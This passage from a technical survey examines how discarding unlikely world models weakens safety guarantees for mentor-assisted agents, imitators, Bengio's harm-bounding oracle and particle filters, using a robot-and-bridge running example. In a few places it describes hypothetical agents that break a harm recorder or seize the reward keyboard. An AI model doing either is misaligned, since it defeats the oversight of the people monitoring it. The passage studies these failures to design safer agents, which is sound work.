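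For the bridge, μ_E is the cracked-bridge model, with a prior of 0.04. To keep the chance of failure to 1%, the robot must set 1 − β to 0.0004. It could still fail if the first three crossings all rattle, which has a probability of one in a thousand on a sound bridge. The loose-bridge model then gets nearly all the credence, and the cracked-bridge model drops to 0.00039, just low enough for the robot to discard it. With β at 0.90, the formula's lower bound on the probability is −1.5, so it guarantees nothing.

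The same proof covers many events at once because it depends on only one condition. If the credence in μ never falls too far, the agent respects every event E whose c_E is above a given level. The designers don't have to describe these events or even think of them, but their class of world models must contain the matching μ_E. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by limiting E to events that a program can detect within the computing limits they set for the models.

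The guarantee covers only the first occurrence of E, because μ_E is refuted if rewards continue afterward. It also depends on a mentor who won't cause the catastrophe. And it applies to harmless novelties as much as to disasters. For example, turning left on a Tuesday for the first time is a simple, unprecedented event, so an agent with a very small ε will leave that to the mentor too.

### How little the agent may discard

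Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 0.01 and describing E takes 20 extra bits, so that c_E is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The prior weight of μ_E is about 10⁻⁸. For a failure bound of 1%, the agent must discard less than a hundredth of that weight, or about 10⁻¹⁰ of its credence. An agent that keeps 99.9% of its credence discards up to 0.1%, which is ten million times this limit.

The formula depends on w(μ), and no designer would expect to give the exact truth much weight in advance. Cohen and Hutter argue that this matters less than it seems. If the mentor chooses the first N actions, the agent can then use its posterior as its new prior, and the weight on μ may be large by that point. The next table shows the largest permitted value of 1 − β for a failure bound of 1%, before and after experience raises w(μ) from 0.01 to 0.9.

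| Extra bits to describe E | w(μ) = 0.01 | w(μ) = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 40 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The reply is right about w(μ), but experience does not change c_E until E happens. The mentor's help improves the guarantee by a factor of 90 in every row, while 20 more bits of description weaken it by a factor of about a million.

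A cut-off this low also gives up most of the computing time that pruning was supposed to save. To keep μ_E, the agent also has to keep every likelier model, and if μ_E has a weight of 10⁻⁸, there may be as many as a hundred million of them. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that they gave up tractability to get their result and that their agent is practical only for very simple model classes. They hope that tractable approximations will preserve the guarantee.

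### Copying the mentor instead

A looser cut-off is enough for an agent that only has to copy its mentor. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents such an agent, whose models describe the mentor rather than the world. The agent uses the relative rule, which keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models at least as likely, itself included.

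The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any retained model assigns to the mentor choosing it. Suppose one retained model assigns probability 0.7 to the mentor going left and 0.3 to the mentor going right, while another assigns 0.5 to each. The imitator goes left with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.3, and asks the mentor to decide in the remaining 20% of cases. It asks more often when the retained models' probabilities differ more.

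The true model of the mentor stays in the retained set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. As long as it stays there, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the mentor would. If the true model has a prior weight of 0.01, a failure bound of 1% requires an α of 10⁻⁴. That is a million times larger than the 10⁻¹⁰ the pessimistic agent needs, because the imitator's guarantee doesn't require any catastrophe model to stay in the set.

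The researchers tested the imitator on a fictional travel agency with three clients. For each request, the mentor sends four yes-or-no answers to a restaurant team, such as whether the place should have a Michelin star. Each answer is yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. The imitator has twelve probabilities to learn, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the mentor. A client quits once the recommendations look a hundred times more likely under some other set of tastes than under the client's own.

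In 20 runs of 2¹⁵ (32,768) steps with α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the mentor an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Only three steps in eight bring a request for a recommendation, so the mentor handled about 4% of the recommendations. In the run that the paper describes in detail, the imitator was still very cautious after 1,000 steps. For example, the mentor would have given client 2 one set of answers with probability 0.22. The retained models' estimates of that probability ranged from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest.

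The proven limit on questions is much weaker than this result. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole life is at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. A finite sum means that θ has to shrink, though the questions may never stop entirely. Making α ten times smaller multiplies the limit by a thousand. In the travel agency, with 17 actions and equal priors, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, for runs in which the imitator asked 487 times. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof could improve it.

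They also prove that events very unlikely with the mentor in charge remain unlikely with the imitator, but the bound contains the same α⁻³. With the travel agency's numbers, the bound is informative only for events with a probability below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹), and no event that can occur in 32,768 steps is that improbable. The travel agency example is therefore much better evidence than the theorems that a low cut-off can be practical, although only for a small problem in which the true model was on the list from the start.

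### An oracle that bounds the harm

A third design only checks actions that another agent chooses. Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2024 and revised the paper in 2025. Their Bayesian oracle estimates an upper limit on the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if that limit is above a threshold. They compare the oracle's theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that person, but the committee's highest estimate of the risk is always at least as high as that person's.

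The first of their two bounds assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and that no two theories predict the same distribution. The oracle multiplies each theory's credence by its predicted probability of harm, then finds the theory with the largest product. After enough data, the harm probability under that theory is at least as high as the true one, because the true theory eventually has more credence than any other. Another theory with less credence can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm.

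This bound needs no cut-off, but the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough. Suppose that the true theory still has a credence of only 0.05 and predicts harm with probability 0.5, while a false one has a credence of 0.95 and predicts harm with probability 0.1. The products of credence and harm probability are 0.025 and 0.095, so the oracle reports 0.1 when the true risk is 0.5. An agent's observations are also rarely independent, because its earlier actions affect what it sees next.

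The second bound does not need that assumption. It uses the same relative rule as the imitator to choose which theories to keep, then takes the highest harm probability that any of them predicts. Let P(i*) be the prior of the true theory. If α is below δP(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the oracle's bound is never below the true harm probability, at any time or for any action. By the same martingale argument as before, with probability at least 1 − δ, the credence in the true theory never falls below δP(i*) and so stays above α. The rule keeps every theory whose credence is at least α, so it always keeps the true one.

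The condition on α can't be much weaker in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the first observation has probability δ under the true theory and is certain under a rival, and the two theories make the same predictions from then on. That observation occurs with probability δ, and when it does, it cuts the odds of the true theory by a factor of 1/δ, which no later evidence can reverse.

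The guarantee can also be proved without pruning. In that version, the oracle takes the largest product of credence and harm probability over all theories and divides it by δP(i*). If δ and P(i*) are both 0.01, the divisor is 10⁻⁴, so a theory with a credence of 0.001 that predicts certain harm gives an upper bound of 10, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Pruning improves the guarantee here because the oracle can ignore theories that predict harm but whose credence has fallen so low that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of them is true.

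### How many theories the oracle must keep

A small α makes for a large retained set. Each theory that the rule admits has at least a fraction α of the total credence up to and including its own, so it raises the running total by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α). If the likeliest theory has credence P_top, a retained set of N theories has a total credence of at least

P_top · (1/(1 − α))^(N−1).

That total cannot exceed 1. Since −ln(1 − α) is close to α when α is small, taking logarithms shows that N is at most roughly ln(1/P_top)/α. If α is 10⁻⁴ and P_top is 0.5, the limit is about 6,900 theories.

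The ranking also implies a simpler limit of 1/α theories in the set, because every retained theory has at least as much credence as the last one admitted, and that one has at least a fraction α of the set's total credence. This is the tighter limit whenever P_top is below about 0.37, and a set of equally likely theories can reach it. For a 1% failure bound and a prior of 0.01 on the truth, the oracle may therefore have to compare the predictions of ten thousand theories for every action it checks.

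Comparing ten thousand predictions is feasible if each theory takes little compute to run. Finding the right ten thousand theories is harder, and Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating this set is much more difficult than approximating the posterior. They suggest training a neural network to propose theories that are plausible and predict a high probability of harm, but then the guarantee also depends on the network not missing any such theories.

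### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested both bounds on their ten-armed exploding slot machine. The machine's hidden string of zeros and ones has 1,024 possible values, so the oracle starts with 1,024 equally likely theories. An episode lasts up to 25 steps and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm. They ran 10,000 episodes and compared the two guardrails with one that uses the plain average over all theories and a "cheating" one that knows the true string.

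The results depended strongly on α. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few arms and the machine exploded often, because the retained theories usually underestimated the harm of the dangerous arms. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. The guardrail based on the first bound was about as cautious as the one with α close to 0, even though its assumption of independent data did not hold.

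The explosions at high α are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees nothing above 0.001. With a prior of 1/1,024 on each string, a 5% failure bound requires α to be below about 0.00005. The experiment suggests that when α is low enough for the guarantee to apply, the agent can hardly act. At middling values, where the set of models is moderately pruned, the guardrail's worst-case check had no clear advantage over plain averaging in this test. It sometimes produced less reward and more explosions, and sometimes the reverse.

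The threshold for rejecting an arm also matters. Even the cheating guardrail often let the machine explode when it accepted arms with a harm probability of up to 0.1. If every step carried exactly that risk, a 25-step episode would end in an explosion 93% of the time. Even an oracle that never underestimates harm needs a threshold low enough for the number of actions it will approve.

The slot machine experiment also had no mentor. When the guardrail rejected every arm, the episode ended, whereas the pessimistic agent and the imitator would have asked a mentor for help. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems and suggest adding a mentor as one way to limit it.

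### Which model has to survive

In all three designs, the cut-off must be lower than the permitted chance of failure multiplied by the prior of one particular model, but which model that is depends on the design. The table uses a permitted chance of failure of 1%, a prior of 0.01 on the true model and a catastrophe that takes 20 bits to describe.

| Design | Model that must survive | Its prior | Required cut-off | What people must supply |
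|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | A false copy of the true world in which E ends all reward | 10⁻⁸ | 1 − β below 10⁻¹⁰ | A mentor who won't cause E |
| Imitator | The true model of the mentor | 0.01 | α below 10⁻⁴ | A mentor worth copying |
| Oracle | The true theory, including what counts as harm | 0.01 | α below 10⁻⁴ | Information about harm |

The pessimistic agent needs a false model to keep it safe when the reward doesn't reflect the harm. If the true model predicts that a heavy load ends all reward, keeping that model is enough. But suppose the overloaded bridge holds while a footpath underneath collapses, and nobody has told the robot that this matters. The true model predicts both the collapse and a normal reward, so only a model that wrongly predicts that the reward will stop will keep the robot away.

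The oracle can use a cut-off a million times higher because it relies on others to supply theories that define harm and data that bear on the question. Bengio and colleagues leave producing such data to future work. A designer who knows which disasters to fear, and can recognise them in the records, gets much more safety from the same amount of computation by using the oracle. The pessimistic agent is meant for disasters that no one has thought of, and it needs the lower cut-off because no one has defined them.

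### When the truth is missing or the records are wrong

All of these guarantees assume that the true model is on the list and has a positive prior. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. An observer watches a fair coin but considers only two theories, such as heads two thirds of the time and heads one third of the time. The odds between the theories follow a random walk, and the observer becomes nearly certain of each theory infinitely often. For any cut-off, the observer will at times discard the first theory and at other times the second, without ever approaching the truth.

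The assumption is almost harmless if the class contains every computable model, but no computer can work through such a class, and one small enough to use will probably leave out the truth. Cohen and colleagues concede that the assumption is often infeasible in practice, since a model of a person will never match the person exactly. They add that choosing α requires estimating the truth's prior weight, and that they have no general advice on how to do this. If a designer overestimates that weight a hundredfold, the failure bound will be a hundred times worse than intended, and the agent's behaviour may not reveal the mistake.

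Faulty records can lead the oracle to drop the true theory even when it is on the list. Suppose the list includes one theory about when harm happens and another about when somebody records it. With a small enough α, both theories probably stay in the retained set until the recorder first fails. The guardrail can therefore block a first attempt at tampering with the recorder if the first theory counts tampering as harm. After a failure, the data come from the second theory, and the theorem's guarantee applies to that theory. The oracle's figure is then a reliable limit on the probability of *recorded* harm, which an agent can lower by breaking the recorder.

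Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about rewards. Suppose an operator types in the agent's reward. In one model, the reward is the operator's satisfaction, and in another it is whatever number appears at the keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that retains both models would judge that plan by the first, in which the agent would probably earn very little. They present the argument as informal and ask for more rigour before anyone relies on it.

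### Later work

Bengio has since moved towards averaging over theories, with less emphasis on the worst one. He and his colleagues published a plan in 2025 for a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, in which they apply the worst case mainly to what the safety rules mean. The guardrail estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a rule, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. As a first step, they propose adapting an existing language model to write short explanations of what might go wrong. Existing models can already do this, but the explanations a model fails to write are in effect pruned, and nobody knows how much credence they deserved.

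Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the plan further. Many of them work at LawZero, a research organisation that is building such a system. Their predictor approximates the posterior average, and the guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold. (The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The paper calls the threshold α, but it has nothing to do with the α of the relative rule.)

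If the robot used a rule of this kind and kept all its models, a heavy load might raise its probability of a collapse from 0.0001 to 0.05. A low threshold would catch this increase of 6.3 in log-odds. If the robot dropped the cracked-bridge model, the load would not raise the probability, so even a low threshold would not be crossed.

The main theorem of the 2026 paper bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. To cause a serious disaster, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that such predictors are rare to begin with and that nothing in the training favours them. Its example is a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail makes 10,000 separate safety judgements, each with a 1% chance of a dangerous error. If the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

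Pruning gives reason to doubt that errors would be so independent. A predictor that has lost one catastrophe model will underestimate the harm whenever only that model predicted it, even if the predictor is not deceptive. The theorem does not assume independence, but according to the paper, the two quantities in its bound can't be directly computed in practice. Bengio and colleagues also limit their claim to safety as measured against the posterior, and they leave open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

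Two other papers from 2026 stay closer to the pessimistic agent. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that averages over all computable environments and yields to a mentor when the value it expects falls to a fixed negative level. It yields for safety only a constant number of times. Over the first T steps, the expected number of further steps it spends learning from the mentor grows no faster than T^(2/3) · log T, so the mentor's share of the steps shrinks towards zero. Cohen and Hutter could not give a finite rate of this kind.

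*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) is relevant to whether tractable approximations will preserve the guarantees. It derives margins within which an agent with an approximate predictor still makes the same decisions about when to ask the mentor. But it also gives a counterexample in which preserving those decisions doesn't ensure that the agent avoids the harmful event. Designers who replace the full set of models with an approximation therefore have to check both whether the agent still asks at the right times and what it does when it doesn't ask.

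## What happens if a dropped model can never come back?

The pessimistic agent, the imitator and the oracle can all bring back a model they have dropped. An agent that permanently deletes models may lose the true one. Kosoy worked out how much this risk hurts an agent that can ask a mentor for help.

### Why the learner needs a mentor

Kosoy's two-action example showed that no agent can reliably avoid traps unaided. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Most theories of trial-and-error learning avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that somebody regularly resets the agent to its starting point. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for regular resets eventually enter every trap they encounter.

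A mentor can supply the missing knowledge. Kosoy's mentor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must take a best long-term action with a probability above some minimum p. An earlier essay, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, introduced conditions like these to replace a much stronger requirement that the mentor's most likely action be the best one. The mentor can therefore be quite unskilled, and if every action is safe, it can even act at random.

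Each of the agent's world models has two parts, one for how the world responds to actions and one for how the mentor behaves. This lets the agent learn about traps without entering them, because an action the mentor sometimes takes cannot lead to a trap.

### The algorithm

The agent starts with equal credence in N models and divides time into intervals of T steps. It then proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws one model at random according to its credences.
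2. At each step, it finds the best action under the drawn model. It takes that action if the mentor might take it under every surviving model.
3. If there is any surviving model under which the mentor would never take that action, the agent lets the mentor act instead and watches.
4. It updates its credences on what the mentor did, if it asked, and on what happened next.
5. It sets the credence of every model below the cut-off η to zero and renormalises the rest.

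If the agent deletes the drawn model partway through an interval, then for the rest of the interval it takes only actions that the mentor might take under every surviving model. When no such action exists, it asks the mentor.

Suppose the delivery robot comes to a new bridge and gives credence 0.5 to both a sound-bridge model and a cracked-bridge model. The mentor carries a heavy load half the time if the bridge is sound and never if it is cracked. When the robot draws the sound model, it plans to carry a heavy load, but it asks the mentor because the cracked model still has some credence. If the mentor carries a heavy load across, credence in the cracked model falls to zero, and the robot can carry heavy loads by itself from then on. If the mentor carries a light load, credence in the cracked model rises to two thirds.

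Step 5 lets the robot take calculated risks, and the proof also uses it to limit how many questions the agent asks. Every surviving model has a credence of at least η, so any doubt that makes the agent ask is backed by at least that much credence. On average, the agent then gains information roughly proportional to ηp from the mentor's response. Its initial uncertainty is only ln N in the same units, so the expected number of questions is at most roughly ln N/(ηp).

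### What the regret bound charges for

Regret here is the value the agent loses compared with the best policy for the world it is in, with all values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Averaged over the N models as possible truths, Kosoy's bound on the regret is a constant times

ηN + B/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N/η) + (1 − γ)T ln N (1/p + |A|)/η².

Here γ is the discount factor, |A| is the number of actions, and B measures how bad a nonfatal mistake can be.

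The first term, ηN, covers the loss from deleting the true model. B/T covers recoverable mistakes, such as ending an interval in a poor position, and shrinks as intervals get longer. The square-root term covers the reward the agent loses by following wrong models before their predictions fail. The last term covers the loss from asking the mentor. One of its factors of 1/η comes from the number of questions. The other arises because the agent's credence in the true model may be as low as η, in which case it rarely draws that model. The last two terms come from keeping unlikely models, and both grow as the cut-off falls.

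Kosoy balances these four terms by shrinking η in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and growing T in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). All four terms then shrink at the same rate. The last one, for example, is proportional to (1 − γ) · (1 − γ)^(−1/4) / (1 − γ)^(1/2) = (1 − γ)^(1/4). The first term would dominate if η shrank more slowly, and the last would dominate if η shrank faster.

A patient agent can therefore use a lower cut-off, because it has longer to benefit from the answers to its early questions. But the improvement is slow because of the fourth root. Leaving constants aside, a discount factor of 0.9999 gives an η of 0.1. To bring η down to 0.01, the agent has to look about a hundred million steps ahead.

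Kosoy also gives a bound that holds separately for each model that might be true. With ten models, two actions, a p of 0.1, the unspecified constant set to 1 and no loss from non-fatal mistakes, the bound stays above 1 until the agent looks about 28 million steps ahead. Regret can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at shorter horizons. The theorem shows that learning with traps is possible in principle, but it guarantees little for an agent with an ordinary horizon.

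### The chance of deleting the truth

The ηN term comes from adding up the chances that each deletion removes the true model. If the agent's prior is right about how likely each model is to be true, deleting a model with a credence below η has a chance below η of removing the true one. The agent can delete at most N − 1 models before it removes the last one, so the total chance of losing the true model is at most η(N − 1). With ten models and a cut-off of 0.01, this bound is 9 × 0.01, or 9%.

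That figure is an average over the ten possible truths, so the risk could be higher for one of them. The martingale argument used for the pessimistic agent limits that risk. The agent deletes the true model only if the inverse of its credence in that model rises from 10 to 100. The chance of this is at most 10%, whichever model is true, and deleting false models along the way only makes it less likely.

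The next table shows the benefits and drawbacks of a lower cut-off, assuming ten models and a p of 0.1. It uses the exact constant from Kosoy's proof to calculate an upper limit on the expected number of questions asked while the true model remains.

| Cut-off η | Chance of deleting the truth, at most | Expected questions to the mentor, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45% | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 6,100 |
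| 0.001 | 0.9% | 61,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09% | 610,000 |

Both columns give upper limits from the proof, and a real agent might do much better. Under these limits, making the deletion ten times less likely takes ten times as many questions.

The assumption of equal priors matters a great deal, because a catastrophe model normally starts with far less credence than the true model it copies. Under equal priors, the two models have the same credence until the mentor's behaviour separates them, so until then the cut-off cannot remove one and keep the other. With unequal priors, a cracked-bridge model that started below η would probably be dropped at the first update, however well it had predicted. The average bound would still hold, because the agent's prior gives that model a low probability.

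### Evidence that comes too late

Suppose the new bridge creaks on 60% of light crossings if it is cracked and on 20% if it is sound. The robot draws the cracked model, so it carries light loads without asking, and the first seven crossings are quiet. A quiet crossing has probability 0.4 under the cracked model and 0.8 under the sound one, so each one halves the odds of cracked to sound. After seven, the odds are 1 to 128 and the credence in the cracked model is 0.0078, which is below the threshold η of 0.01, so the robot deletes that model.

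This is a reasonable decision, since a cracked bridge stays quiet for seven crossings in a row only 0.16% of the time. But suppose the next five light crossings all creak. Each creak triples the odds of cracked to sound, so a robot that had kept the model would now have odds of 243 to 128, or a credence of about 65%. For the robot that deleted it, the credence stays at zero. It is certain that the bridge is sound, and it will carry the next heavy load without asking. (Sampling methods can lose a model in a similar way, by failing to draw it.)

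Kosoy's algorithm has no test that would reveal this mistake. It breaks down only if an observation is impossible under every surviving model, because renormalising then means dividing by zero. Kosoy allows any behaviour at that point and suggests going back to equal credences as one option. Five creaks in a row have a probability of one in 3,125 on a sound bridge, which is not zero, so they don't trigger the reset. A designer could add an alarm for runs of observations this improbable under all the surviving models, but the agent would still need a stored copy of the deleted models to recover properly.

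### What the guarantee leaves out

In Kosoy's calculation, utility lies between 0 and 1, so deleting the true model can lower it by at most 1, and a 9% chance of deleting that model adds at most 0.09 to the regret. That may be acceptable if the worst outcome is losing the robot. If a collapse would also kill people on the footpath below, the same scale has to include their deaths, and a regret of 0.09 could then outweigh the value of all the deliveries.

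In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has no mentor. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts, for a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower limit. Acting is worthwhile in the most familiar situation, and the reward for acting can change only at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

They prove that caution is necessary. If situations vary so widely that their average distance from the familiar one is infinite, there is a world in which any agent that always acts on the first step has infinite expected regret. The reward there falls steadily with distance, so the expected loss from that first action exceeds everything the agent could gain later. They also prove that caution isn't always enough. If every situation is far from the familiar one, the agent can't safely find out whether acting is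 harmless or disastrous, and no algorithm does well in both cases. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops acting in any part of that region where the evidence shows harm.

Kosoy's guarantee also requires a finite list of models that includes the true one, and a mentor who never enters a trap. Every model on the list assumes that the mentor's actions are safe, so if the mentor made a mistake, the agent would treat that action as safe to repeat. The mentor's skill is less important than its safety. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* proves a regret bound for a case in which the agent almost certainly averts a catastrophe that the mentor alone would almost certainly fail to avert.

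### Pruning with a return date

Programs that solve games with hidden information, such as poker, show how an algorithm can skip unpromising options without discarding them permanently. *Regret-Based Pruning in Extensive-Form Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2015) improved a method in which a program plays against itself over many iterations. For each action, the program keeps a running total of how much more it would have earned by taking that action than by following its current strategy. It normally plays only actions with a positive total.

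If an action's total is −1,000 and each iteration can raise it by at most 1, the total can't become positive for a thousand iterations, so the program can skip everything that follows from that action until then. It then works out the best response to the opponent's average strategy over the skipped iterations and updates its totals as if it had played that response in each of them. The program is still guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, and in experiments it ran more than ten times as fast as with an older form of pruning. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Pruning*, proved that a later version also needs less memory.

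A similar schedule would work for world models if no observation could change their odds by more than a known factor, which is 3 on the creaking bridge. A model with odds of 1 to 1,000,000 needs nine creaks in a row to get back above a credence of 0.01, so the robot can ignore it for eight crossings without changing any decision. The robot would have to recheck the cracked model, which it deleted at 1 to 128, after one crossing.

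To rescore a model on its return, the agent has to store the model and the observations needed to score it. Here, the counts of quiet and creaking crossings are enough. If a model's predictions depend on the whole history, the agent has to store all of it. An agent could also rescore its stored models at fixed intervals, which is simpler, but a model might become likely enough to restore before the next rescoring. If one observation can change the odds by any amount, this risk remains however short the interval is.

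Restoring a dropped model helps only if it happens before the dangerous action. A game-solving program can always go back to a branch it skipped, but a robot that has fallen into the river gains nothing when the cracked-bridge model returns. Light crossings of the first cracked bridge were as quiet as those of a sound bridge, so no safe observation would favour the cracked-bridge model over the sound-bridge model, and the agent would never restore it in time. Reversible pruning can correct for misleading evidence, but a catastrophe model with a low prior stays excluded unless the agent lowers its cut-off.

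### Asking for help without deleting the truth

Later researchers have looked for guarantees that don't depend on a list of world models. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that Bayesian methods require the list to include the true model, or one close to it, and a posterior that is feasible to compute. Their agent instead relies on similarity between situations. They assume that an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar situation as what the mentor would do there, with the extra risk at most proportional to the distance between the two.

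The agent tries to maximise its probability of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. They also give an algorithm for cases where the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. As T grows, the share of steps in which the agent asks falls to zero, and so does its total extra risk compared with the mentor.

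The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this result to agents that also have to earn reward, in worlds with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes. The agent stores examples of what the mentor did. Before acting, it looks for a stored example of the mentor taking the same action in a nearby state. If it finds none, it asks the mentor for help.

One version of the algorithm also gives a weight to each candidate for the mentor's policy. When a check finds that a policy disagrees with the mentor, the algorithm multiplies that policy's weight by about 0.37 and then renormalises, so no weight reaches zero. Safety does not depend only on these weights, because an agent that trusts the wrong policy can still act alone only by doing something the mentor did in a similar state, which limits the harm.

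This protection requires many questions when states are complicated. If n numbers describe a state, the limits on both questions and regret over T steps grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, over a million steps that is about 3% of steps for n = 1 and 53% for n = 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it must measure the distance between states perfectly. It also aims only to match the mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can eventually outperform a mentor who is safe but often picks poor actions.

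The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* keeps every model, so it can't drop the true one. It considers very large negative rewards possible, although real rewards never fall below 0, and this makes it wary of anything new. The size of the worst reward it imagines must be at least a constant times 2ᵇ to ensure that it never causes a given event before a mentor does, where b is the number of bits needed to describe the event. The expected number of times it yields to a mentor for safety is at most that size multiplied by ln(1/w)/(1 − γ), where w is the prior weight of the true model. For a 20-bit event, with the constant set to 1, a w of 0.01 and a γ of 0.99, the limit is about 480 million. No computer can run this agent exactly.

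## How do sampling methods lose track of rare dangers?

So far, each agent has worked from an explicit list of world models with a credence for each. Many robots can't keep such a list, because quantities like position and speed have infinitely many possible values. They draw a limited number of samples instead, and the calculation leaves out a rare danger whenever no sample contains it. This happens even if nobody sets a cut-off. Unlike beam search, which drops the same low-scoring options every time, sampling misses different dangers on different runs.

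### The particle filter

A particle filter tracks something that a robot can't observe directly, such as its own position or the condition of a bridge. Each particle is one complete guess about this hidden state, so a guess that includes a cracked bridge does the work of the cracked-bridge model. The share of particles that include the crack serves as the robot's credence in it. According to Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, about 1,000 particles are enough for many applications. After each action and observation, the filter takes three steps:

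1. It predicts, by simulating what the action would do from each particle's state, including chance events such as a wheel slipping.
2. It weights each particle by the probability of the actual observation in that particle's state.
3. It resamples, by drawing a new set of the same size from the old one in proportion to the weights. The same particle can be drawn several times, and a particle with a low weight may not be drawn at all.

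The bridge creaks on 60% of light crossings if it is cracked and on 20% if it is sound. The filter has 1,000 particles, and the bridge is cracked in 50 of them. After a quiet crossing, each cracked particle gets a weight of 0.4 and each sound one a weight of 0.8, so resampling leaves about 26 cracked particles on average. After five more quiet crossings, the average is below one, and the filter has more likely than not lost every cracked particle.

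Resampling can delete a state even when no evidence counts against it. On the robot's original bridge, a light crossing had the same probability whether the bridge was sound or cracked, so exact updating left the odds unchanged. In a particle filter, the number of cracked particles changes at random with every resampling, and once it reaches zero it stays there. If 50 of 1,000 particles start out cracked and the filter resamples after every crossing, all the particles end up sound in 95% of runs and cracked in the other 5%, after about 400 crossings on average. Each robot therefore becomes certain that the bridge is sound or certain that it is cracked, even though the average credence in the crack across many robots is still 5%.

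Gammelli and colleagues describe a similar problem, called particle depletion, in robots that map their surroundings as they move. Over a long route, repeated weighting and resampling leave only a few distinct hypotheses.

### How often the samples miss the danger

If a state has probability p, the chance that N independent samples contain no instance of it is

(1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 0.0001 and N = 1,000, the chance that all the samples miss the danger is about 90%. At the earlier stakes of 10,000 to 1, a danger starts to matter at about this value of p.

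| Probability of the state | Missed by 100 samples | Missed by 1,000 | Missed by 10,000 | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 | about 300 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | about 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% | about 30,000 |
| 0.000001 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | about 3 million |

Drawing N samples sets a rough cut-off at a credence of 1/N, because a state with less credence than that gets less than one sample on average.

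Finding a rare danger in one sample gives a poor estimate of its probability. One cracked particle in a thousand implies a credence of 0.001, which is ten times too high if the true figure is 0.0001. With that true figure, a thousand-particle estimate is zero about 90% of the time and at least ten times too high the rest of the time, although it is correct on average. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) gives the typical relative error as about 1/√(mp) for m samples of an event with probability p. Estimating a probability of 0.0001 to within about 10% therefore takes a million samples.

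### Why a missing state usually stays missing

Weighting and resampling only reuse existing particles, so a lost state can return only if the prediction step moves a particle into it. If the bridge was cracked from the start, the prediction step simulates no event that cracks it, so the loss is as permanent as a deletion in Kosoy's algorithm.

A filter has a better chance of detecting a fault that can develop along the way. If a wheel jams with probability 0.0001 per step, a filter with 1,000 particles simulates a jam about once every ten steps. But the simulated fault also has to match the real one. In *Real-time Fault Detection and Situational Awareness for Rovers* (2004), Dearden, Willeke and colleagues report that particles in a standard filter occasionally jumped to a fault state but died out immediately because it was the wrong fault.

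Resampling also hides the problem, because it compares particles only with one another. If every particle predicts the observation badly, the filter still copies the least bad ones. A common remedy adds a few randomly placed particles at every step, which Gammelli and colleagues suggest for a robot that somebody has picked up and moved without its sensors registering it. This works if random particles have a fair chance of landing near the truth, but they are much less likely to hit one specific fault among thousands.

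### Sampling by risk as well as credence

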